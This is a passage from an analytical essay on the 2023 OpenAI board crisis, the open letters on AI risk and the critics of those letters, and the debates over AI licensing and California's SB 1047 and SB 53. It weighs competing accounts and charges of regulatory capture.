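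Toner disputed Sutskever's account as soon as it became public. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she called this part of it false, writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with his recollection that other directors had supported a merger. The two accounts are closer than the article suggests. Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, although the article describes him as having identified her as the person who suggested the merger.

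The accounts do conflict on how much support the idea had, and Toner's own testimony falls between them. Asked about making Dario Amodei the chief executive, she said, "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which credits The Verge. A director can consider an option without supporting it, but her answer is more favorable to the idea than her post suggests, and Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have mistaken interest for support.

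Press reports in 2023 said that Amodei had declined to negotiate. This is compatible with Sutskever's memory of Anthropic's excitement, because Anthropic could have liked the idea at first and dropped it after considering the contracts. Sutskever said the talks lasted "extremely briefly" and ended over obstacles that Anthropic raised, though he did not know what they were. Investors' rights are one likely obstacle, since Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic.

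The talks would prove a plot only if Anthropic had been part of the plan before the firing. That is unlikely, because the directors' search for a successor suggests they had not settled what to do after Friday. They first appointed Murati, who had worked with Altman for years. They also reportedly approached Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Neither had any known connection with effective altruism, and both turned the board down. The directors also negotiated with Altman himself that weekend, and finally chose Shear.

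Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a weak source because it is an AI-written summary of a news article, gives a similar explanation. It describes the directors turning to more extreme options after the executive team threatened to resign and Murati became unwilling to serve. But if the Anthropic call took place on the Saturday, they reached that point very quickly.

The merger idea was open to criticism even though it was improvised. Schizer criticised OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 deals with Microsoft because, on the facts he was asked to assume, the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return. If the directors had agreed to a merger over a weekend, with a competitor one of them had just praised, they would have deserved the same criticism. Combining two leading AI companies would also have concentrated power over the technology, which many people in the safety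 movement say they fear.

### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

Critics often quote Toner's reply to the executives that weekend, that the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who reported the remark, could not recall her exact words but thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Many of the staff must have heard this as a director being willing to wreck the company.

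Toner gave the Wall Street Journal a more moderate account of the board's thinking that December. In the interview, which Fortune quoted, she said the goal in firing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and she pointed out that the nonprofit mission comes first in this unusual organisation. Read that way, her remark to the executives meant that the directors' duty was to humanity's interest in safe AGI, and that the company was a means to it.

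OpenAI's 2018 charter supports her on the principle. It defines the organisation's primary fiduciary duty as a duty to humanity. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter therefore does not treat the company's survival as the highest good. Even Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission.

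He added that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'", and the charter supports him. It gives a better-than-even chance of a rival succeeding within two years as a typical trigger for helping that rival. No witness claimed that Anthropic was that close in 2023. The collapse of OpenAI would also likely have been bad from the directors' own point of view, because its researchers would still have known how to build its models, and most of them would probably have gone on building them at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them. Toner was right about the rule, but she seems to have applied it to a situation in which destroying the company would have gained nothing for safety.

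### How employees and investors reversed the decision

Altman worked from his house in San Francisco to get his job back. According to the New Yorker, his helpers included Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman repeatedly insisted that every director who had voted against him should resign. Several investors, including Microsoft, also pressed for his return.

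About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft made the threat believable by offering jobs to all the employees. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Nadella spent much of his two and a half hours of testimony on that weekend. Sutskever, who also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the firing, told the lawyers he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

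The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing put the sale at risk, but it went ahead after Altman returned. This is a reason not to treat the letter as an impartial judgment of the directors. Toner later said that many employees had also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But greed and fear do not adequately explain why 97 per cent of the workforce signed, and some employees liked Altman or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves.

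According to SarkariForms, a site that republishes news reports, the former safety employee Rosie Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her reason had nothing to do with trusting Altman, but she understood at the time that his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Her testimony shows that people who shared the directors' worries about AI could conclude that the firing had made things worse.

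The people who reversed the decision were also within their rights. Employees may resign, a company may offer them work, and a dismissed executive may campaign to come back. They were not much more open than the directors, since most of the bargaining took place in private, and many of them stood to gain more money than the directors did. The analyst Fred Havemeyer told the Washington Post that Nadella had "pulled off a coup of his own". He used the word as loosely as Altman had, since Microsoft used its money to put great pressure on a board that was legally free to ignore it.

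### Who held power afterwards

Formally, no shareholder could outvote the directors, and only a court could easily have stopped them. But the employees and investors OpenAI needed overruled them in five days. Such pressure is a real check on a reckless board, though a troubling one, because it would have worked just as well against a board that was right.

According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified at the trial that OpenAI's founders believed no single person should control AGI, and that they refused to give Musk control of the for-profit business. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was the main thing that kept this principle from depending on the chief executive's good will. The directors kept that power after November 2023, but any later board would know that nearly all of the company's staff might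 leave if it used it.

The new directors probably suited the investors better. Bloomberg reported during the crisis that investors had drawn up a list of possible directors, said to include Bret Taylor, who became chairman. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, and British and American competition authorities began examining its relationship with OpenAI. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control and found "terrifying". However, she is hardly neutral, given her ties to Musk, and Microsoft did not control the board.

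Safety specialists lost influence. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both of its teams working on the long-term risks of AI, and Campbell left along with about half of her team. The failed firing cannot have caused all of this, because she had already seen the company turning from research to products. But if Toner and McCauley wanted to increase the safety movement's power at OpenAI, the result was close to the opposite.

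The nonprofit still exists. During the trial, one of Microsoft's lawyers put the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Musk's lawyers argued that the for-profit business now effectively controls the nonprofit, a dispute that the nonprofit's wealth does not settle. Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports.

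### The blaming of effective altruism

Within days, many people in the technology industry had attributed the firing to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. A Wall Street Journal headline described the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits.

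Khosla stood to lose money and said openly that he was an investor. His argument was more about the directors' competence than about any plot, and Sutskever himself supported some of it by calling the board inexperienced. But Khosla wrote before anyone outside had seen Sutskever's memo, and he could not have known how much of the case against Altman came from the company's own executives.

After the deposition became public, some commentators replied that effective altruists had been blamed for other people's quarrel. Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI, who thought the firing was "overwhelmingly an Ilya & Mira led effort" in which effective altruism played a minor role. Zvi goes further and calls the blame brilliant scapegoating, which he says buried Altman's misdeeds and removed anyone who might oppose commercialisation. He is not neutral either, since he shares many of the safety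 movement's worries.

Eth is mostly right about who started the dispute, but "minor" understates how much the vote mattered. There would have been no majority without Toner and McCauley, and their belief that AI might become extremely dangerous surely affected how much dishonesty they would tolerate. Zvi's stronger claim needs evidence that somebody planned the scapegoating. Altman's helpers did brief the press against the board, but investors who believed in fast progress could easily have reached the same conclusion on their own.

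In any case, the label is weak evidence about whether the directors acted legitimately. OpenAI had promised to put humanity's safety ahead of profit, and Toner testified that this mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Directors who take such a promise seriously are doing what the nonprofit appointed them to do. The objection would be reasonable if they had owed their loyalty to a movement or its donors and put those interests before OpenAI's.

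### Misused powers or a handover to a rival

The evidence supports the view that four directors used lawful powers badly much better than the view that a faction planned to give OpenAI away. The directors had the authority to fire Altman, and his colleagues had given them serious reasons to do so. But they acted without testing those reasons or preparing for the reaction, and they refused to explain themselves when an explanation might still have helped. The main reason for doubt is the Anthropic talks, but these were short, came after the vote and horrified the man who had started the affair.

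Some of the people involved had interests that deserve more attention than Toner's old connection with Open Philanthropy. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service, Poe, and the press named Quora among the businesses that stood to gain from OpenAI's troubles. More than a hundred of OpenAI's customers reportedly contacted Anthropic at the time. Nobody has shown that possible gains for Quora or Anthropic influenced a vote, but anyone who thinks Altman's wealth and investments are relevant to his honesty should want to know about these interests too.

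Some facts would change this judgement if they emerged. The most damaging would be that the directors had an understanding with Anthropic before 16 November, because they would then have dismissed Altman to benefit a competitor and hidden this from the organisation they served. It would be nearly as damaging if they had an undisclosed financial interest in Anthropic, knew the accusations against Altman were false, or had been told by a donor how to vote. Any of these would probably have breached their duty of loyalty, even though they had enough votes under the bylaws to dismiss him.

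OpenAI's lawyers had strong reason to look for such facts. They asked Sutskever under oath whether any director had heard from Anthropic that November, and he said he had heard speculation but nothing definite. He was only one witness, and he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before that autumn, so there could have been earlier contact that he didn't know about. Any messages between the directors and Anthropic from the weeks before the vote would be much better evidence for or against the charge.

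## The open letters of 2023 and the AI ethics critics

In the spring of 2023, two open letters brought the AI safety movement's fears to a wide public and convinced many AI ethics critics that the movement was gaining influence it should not have. One letter warned that AI might cause human extinction. Its signers included Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board fired less than six months later, and Ilya Sutskever, who started the move against him. Signing a letter gives nobody legal power, so the dispute is about how the warnings affected public attention and whom officials listened to afterwards.

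### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause in AI development generally.

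The letter is dated 22 March and became public the following week. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the nonprofit behind it, the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2023). Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

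Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The institute said people had maliciously added fake names before it was ready to publish, and it tightened its checks. No leading company paused its AI development.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio,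 Geoffrey Hinton, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence proposed no policy. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gave the purpose as helping people voice concern about the most severe risks. The heads of three competing companies, none of whom had supported the pause, were probably able to sign it because it was so brief and committed them to nothing.

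### The reply from the authors of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The pause letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation and published a reply on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after Google forced her out.

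They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. In their view, the signatories exaggerated what the systems could do by writing of "powerful digital minds", and made the machines seem responsible for harm when responsibility belongs to the people who build and sell them. They named three harms already happening: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a law that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

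The four critics claimed in their reply that the pause letter addressed none of these harms, which is too strong. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and the watermarks they called for are a remedy for synthetic media. They also wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line the critics quoted with approval. The critics were right, however, that the signatories said nothing about the workers who label data and filter violent material, or about the artists whose work companies had copied.

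Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter set out priorities and a story about AI that benefit the institute's supporters. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk announced xAI less than four months after signing the letter, and a pause would have held back its future competitors. Mitchell had an interest too, because she worked for Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and could lose from strict controls on them, but neither interest shows whether a pause was a good idea.

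Critics of the letters have since tended to treat three claims as one: that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, that the ideas behind it descend from eugenics, and that it presents a few firms and donors as the only fit guardians of AI. Each could be true while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

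Critics who call extinction risk a distraction argue that journalists and legislators have limited time, and that extinction takes up much of it because it makes a more dramatic story than a biased hiring program. They say this leaves less time for people whom AI is already hurting and lets the companies responsible escape rules they would otherwise have faced. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, presents a recent version of this argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says that people who treat superintelligence as destiny make it seem more urgent than democratic governance, the environment or corporate accountability.

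AlgorithmWatch supports this partly by reporting that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a lot for a small field, but it shows distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if it stopped worrying about AI catastrophe, it might well have spent the money on malaria. The critics have a better example in the Alignment Project, a British research fund that AlgorithmWatch also cites. Governments support it together with industry and philanthropists, and a government's research budget could plausibly have paid for studies of discrimination instead.

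The critics' strongest evidence may be the code of practice that the European Union's AI Act called for, which covers companies that make general-purpose models. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, complain that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights became optional. Yet the final code still requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control of them. Someone worried that speculative dangers distract from present ones could reasonably see this as the predicted result. But Birhane and colleagues mention the code as an example of industry influence, and companies had their own reasons to resist duties on human rights, so we can't tell from the code's priorities alone whether they came from concern about speculative dangers or from industry pressure.

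The movement usually replies that people can worry about both present harms and future risks. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and said it had supported the AI Act and other measures against them. The Center for AI Safety likewise said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. Such statements are easy to make, so the institute's later conduct is better evidence. In October 2023 it joined a youth group, Encode Justice, in a letter about both present harms and emerging threats, and in 2026 it began working with Florida's state agencies on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

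Even so, an organisation can care about two problems and still draw the public's attention away from one of them. It matters more whether officials dropped the older concerns once the new ones arrived, and in Europe they mostly did not. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after extinction had been in the headlines that year, and kept its rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing. The fear of catastrophe may even have helped by making AI a subject that ministers could not ignore, though that is as hard to prove as the opposite.

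A more modest version of the complaint does not assume that attention to one risk takes attention from another. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, accept that the dangers safety researchers study are pressing, but think the researchers have defined safety too narrowly. They cite a study that found job postings for writing and coding fell 21 per cent after ChatGPT came out, and those for image creation fell 17 per cent after image generators arrived. They want support for displaced workers and payment for people whose work companies use as training data. This is a disagreement over priorities among people who could work together, and it gives no reason to suspect anyone of using extinction as a cover for other motives. It is also much easier to defend than the claim that fear of extinction has pushed other concerns out.

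### Whether the movement's ideas descend from eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the historical argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to enhance human beings with technology, for example by greatly extending their lives. Extropians hope for limitless progress, singularitarians for runaway machine intelligence, and cosmists for life spreading through space. Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning, and many of them have long worried about AI. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

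Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's argument. First-wave eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave in the 1990s looked to genetic engineering, which seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. Gebru and Torres say that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the other outlooks in the bundle grew out of it or share many members with it. They say the old prejudices persist in these communities, citing remarks by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. They argue that these outlooks drive the race to build AGI. On DAIR's page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power,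 while the language of safety helps the builders "evade accountability".

Some of the history is accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Today's communities also overlap, as many of their members would admit.

The TESCREAL acronym explains much less than its inventors hope. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes it as covering a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label tells us anything. Jaiswal's summary lists both Tallinn, who helped found the institute that called for a pause, and the accelerationist Marc Andreessen among the bundle's influential figures. Torres argues that effective altruists and accelerationists have nearly the same vision of the distant future. Perhaps they do, but they disagree about what governments should do now, and grouping them together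 can't explain that disagreement. The label also fits the list of signatories badly, since many of the scientists who signed the extinction statement have no known connection with any of the seven outlooks.

In a footnote to their 2023 reply, the four critics object that the pause letter calls eugenics only "potentially catastrophic". That wording understates the enormous harm eugenics did. But this small piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the letter lists eugenics, next to human cloning, among the things society had been right to stop.

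Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every step of the history, the risk of catastrophe is the same. It depends on whether companies can build systems more capable than people, whether anyone can control such systems, and whether companies would release them without knowing whether they can be controlled. The origin of an idea is no evidence on any of these points. Galton, a eugenicist, introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to show that algorithms discriminate, and his eugenics is no reason to doubt their findings.

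History can still be a good reason to examine somebody's values. If a donor defends a policy by appealing to trillions of future people, it is fair to ask what kind of people the donor has in mind, and whether their interests are supposed to outweigh those of the poor today. Fear of extinction doesn't require appealing to future people, since a catastrophe would also kill everyone now alive. Anyone who wants to show that the fear is mistaken has to address the technical arguments and what AI researchers expect.

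Goanta and colleagues complain that certain projections of catastrophic risk lack any scientific rigour, and they cite a paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They want researchers to follow the standard practice of risk regulation, which defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its impact. They also recall the panic over in-vitro fertilisation, which is now routine, but allow that AI may deserve different treatment. This is a serious objection, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of human extinction from a technology that does not yet exist, though this also means nobody can show that the probability is negligible.

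Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety that does not depend on their claims about eugenics. They say that engineers can test a machine built for a definite task but cannot design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with well-defined purposes. Many people in the safety movement would agree with at least part of this, and the pause letter's signatories wanted developers to concentrate on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. The two sides disagree less than either usually admits about whether companies should race to build AGI.

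### Whether the letters made a few firms the guardians of AI

The charge most relevant to illegitimate control is that warnings of extinction raise the standing of the people who give them. If AI could kill everyone, the argument runs, only a few careful experts should handle it. The best-known experts run AI companies or depend on those companies and their founders for money. Officials therefore turn to them for advice, and firms building the dangerous technology come to look like humanity's protectors. Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres as saying that companies can then call themselves AI safety organisations while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

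The extinction statement gives this some support. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it, warning that their own products might lead to disaster, and went on building them. Altman had also tried to influence regulation two weeks earlier, when he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Officials and reporters also listen to companies far more than to other groups. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which none of the 25 most quoted people and organisations came from civil society. They also cite a finding that technology company representatives supplied 67 per cent of the New York Times's quotations on the subject, compared with 6 per cent for civil society.

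However, companies already had this kind of access before the letters. Goanta and colleagues report that businesses and their associations sent 52 per cent of the 303 responses to the European Commission's consultation on the AI Act in the summer of 2021. Nongovernmental organisations sent 17 per cent and research institutions 6 per cent. Talk of extinction may have made executives' advice sound weightier in 2023, but it cannot have created this earlier imbalance.

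The pause letter would also be an odd way to make AI companies into guardians. Its signatories wanted the companies to stop their most ambitious work, accept outside audits and answer to new public regulators. The demands and most of the names were public, and the institute did not hide that it had drafted the text with a small circle of advisers. The companies were free to ignore the letter, and they did. The campaign may still have been self-serving, but its complete failure makes it hard to describe as a seizure of control.

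The critics' narrower objection, to how the movement would choose its experts, holds up better than their charge about its motives. The signatories wanted "independent outside experts" to oversee the safety rules but did not explain who would choose them. Few people have the skills and access to examine the most advanced models, and many of them come from the safety movement or used to work at the companies. DAIR's authors also opposed leaving such decisions to academics, many of whom they regard as financially dependent on Silicon Valley. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls. Neither open letter made any provision for these people.

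### How companies try to shape the rules

Birhane and colleagues, themselves critics of the industry, have made the most systematic attempt to classify what companies do. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They used these meetings and the existing literature to build a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, covering practices such as lobbying, revolving doors, sponsorship of research and retaliation against whistleblowers. One entry is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action.

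They then applied the list to 100 news articles. The experts had collected 25 of these. The researchers sampled the other 75 from Reuters reports published around the time of the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, starting from more than 24,000 search results. Two people read each article independently and settled their differences in discussion. They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in 89 of the articles.

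The researchers also recorded how people justified this conduct, and found justifications in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15, and then appeals to national interest. All three are typically arguments for fewer rules. None concerns extinction, even though the sample covered the British summit of November 2023, when extinction was prominent in the news. If companies mainly used fear to capture regulators, one would expect fear to be among the most common justifications. The result fits better with what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms use their influence to weaken regulation.

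The counts are rough. Before they talked, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had not agreed on any. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the experts had picked and in 3 per cent of the Reuters sample, so the results depend heavily on which articles are read. The experts also drew on studies of tobacco, oil and drug companies, which usually play down the dangers of their products, and this may have made the readers slower to notice a company that gains by playing them up. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list counts a company's breach of copyright law as an instance, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is not capture unless a regulator's policy changes as a result.

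In 2025, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made the more pointed argument that companies use safety techniques to avoid oversight. This differs from the complaint about extinction because a company could do it with ordinary safety work. Suppose a developer designs its own tests, runs them on its own model and publishes the results it likes. Legislators may conclude that the problem is under control and drop a bill that would have let outsiders check. Even if the tests were useful and done in good faith, the public would have lost that outside check. Whether this has happened in a given case depends on what legislators would otherwise have done and whether anyone outside the company can repeat the tests.

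## From Altman's licensing proposal to California's AI laws

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Critics soon concluded that he wanted a law to protect OpenAI from competitors. This charge is easier to test than one about attention or the history of ideas, because a proposed rule usually has a text that shows who would have to obey it and what they would have to do.

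### A licence to build AI

Altman (2023) argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for powerful models. Companies would need permission to develop or release any model above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". They would test such models before release, partly with outside help, and publish the results. A broad group of experts would keep the standards up to date.

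Altman was more definite when he answered questions. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would first set up an agency that would license work on the most capable AI and could withdraw a licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted safety tests before deployment and independent audits, according to Hygonews' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*. Kennedy then asked who could run such an agency, and Altman agreed to send him suggestions. People worried about regulatory capture have reason to object to a company recommending its own regulators, though Altman agreed to do so in public and at a senator's request.

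The senators were receptive to Altman's idea. According to Hendrix's (2023) record of the hearing in *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the main dissenter. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." IBM is a much older and larger company than OpenAI, so established firms did not agree on what they wanted from the state.

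Altman did not say where the threshold would be, which was the proposal's weakness. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said the plan was not "ready for prime time". Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's website that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant level of capability without licences or audits. This exemption would protect most start-ups only if the people setting the level chose it well, and OpenAI would surely have advised them.

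### The replies of Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has used the same analogy, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

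Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that October that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were spreading fear of extinction. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry, and that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

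All three had something to lose from licensing. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Ng runs a fund that creates them, and Meta was giving away the weights of its models. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and Howard (2023) reached a similar conclusion out of concern for open societies in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He thought strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail to make people safer and would concentrate power.

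The charge fits Altman's proposal well. A licence controls who may enter a market, and Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more to a business than a subsidy. A licensing agency would also need technical advice, and in 2023 it would have had to get most of it from the few companies able to build the models. The argument for a licence is that, if a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, government approval before release may be the only check that comes early enough. A licence could therefore benefit both the public and OpenAI, and the benefit to OpenAI would not show that Altman had invented the danger.

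Congress never created the agency Altman proposed, so the proposal fails the second step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires an actual shift in policy. Altman also stopped asking for the agency. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 appearance with his return to the Senate in May 2025, when he said the country should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". He also told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership.

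OpenAI abandoned the licensing proposal just as its rivals were getting stronger, which makes it less likely that the proposal was a plan to keep them out. More likely, Altman thought in 2023 that some regulation was inevitable and wanted a say in it, and by 2025 he could hope for very little regulation. This explanation doesn't reflect well on him either. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was calling for rules around the world.

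### SB 1047 and SB 53

While Congress did nothing, California's legislature wrote rules that people can examine in detail. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, so the movement's role in the bill was public. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that drew on advice from experts Newsom had appointed after the veto.

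Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a licence. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but they would have judged the risk themselves. The state attorney general could have sued if they got it wrong. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

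| | Altman's licence proposal (2023) | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a capability threshold that Altman did not define | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and firms that spend over $10 million on substantial further training of such a model | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
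| Duties | Get a licence, test models before release, publish results, accept outside checks | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care, hire an outside auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| Penalties | Loss of the licence | Civil penalties up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, mainly where harm or an imminent threat resulted | Civil penalties on large developers up to $1 million per violation |
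| OpenAI | Proposed it | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Anthropic | Called for testing and audits | Asked for changes, then gave hedged support | Endorsed |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist opposed it | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the signing |
| Google | Preferred to rely on existing agencies | Opposed | Took no prominent position; trade groups it belongs to opposed |
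| Investors | Andreessen opposed it | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed | Andreessen Horowitz criticised regulation by individual states |
| Safety groups | Many favoured licensing | Sponsored and supported | Sponsored and supported |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that a few leading companies wanted California to protect them from competition. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI.

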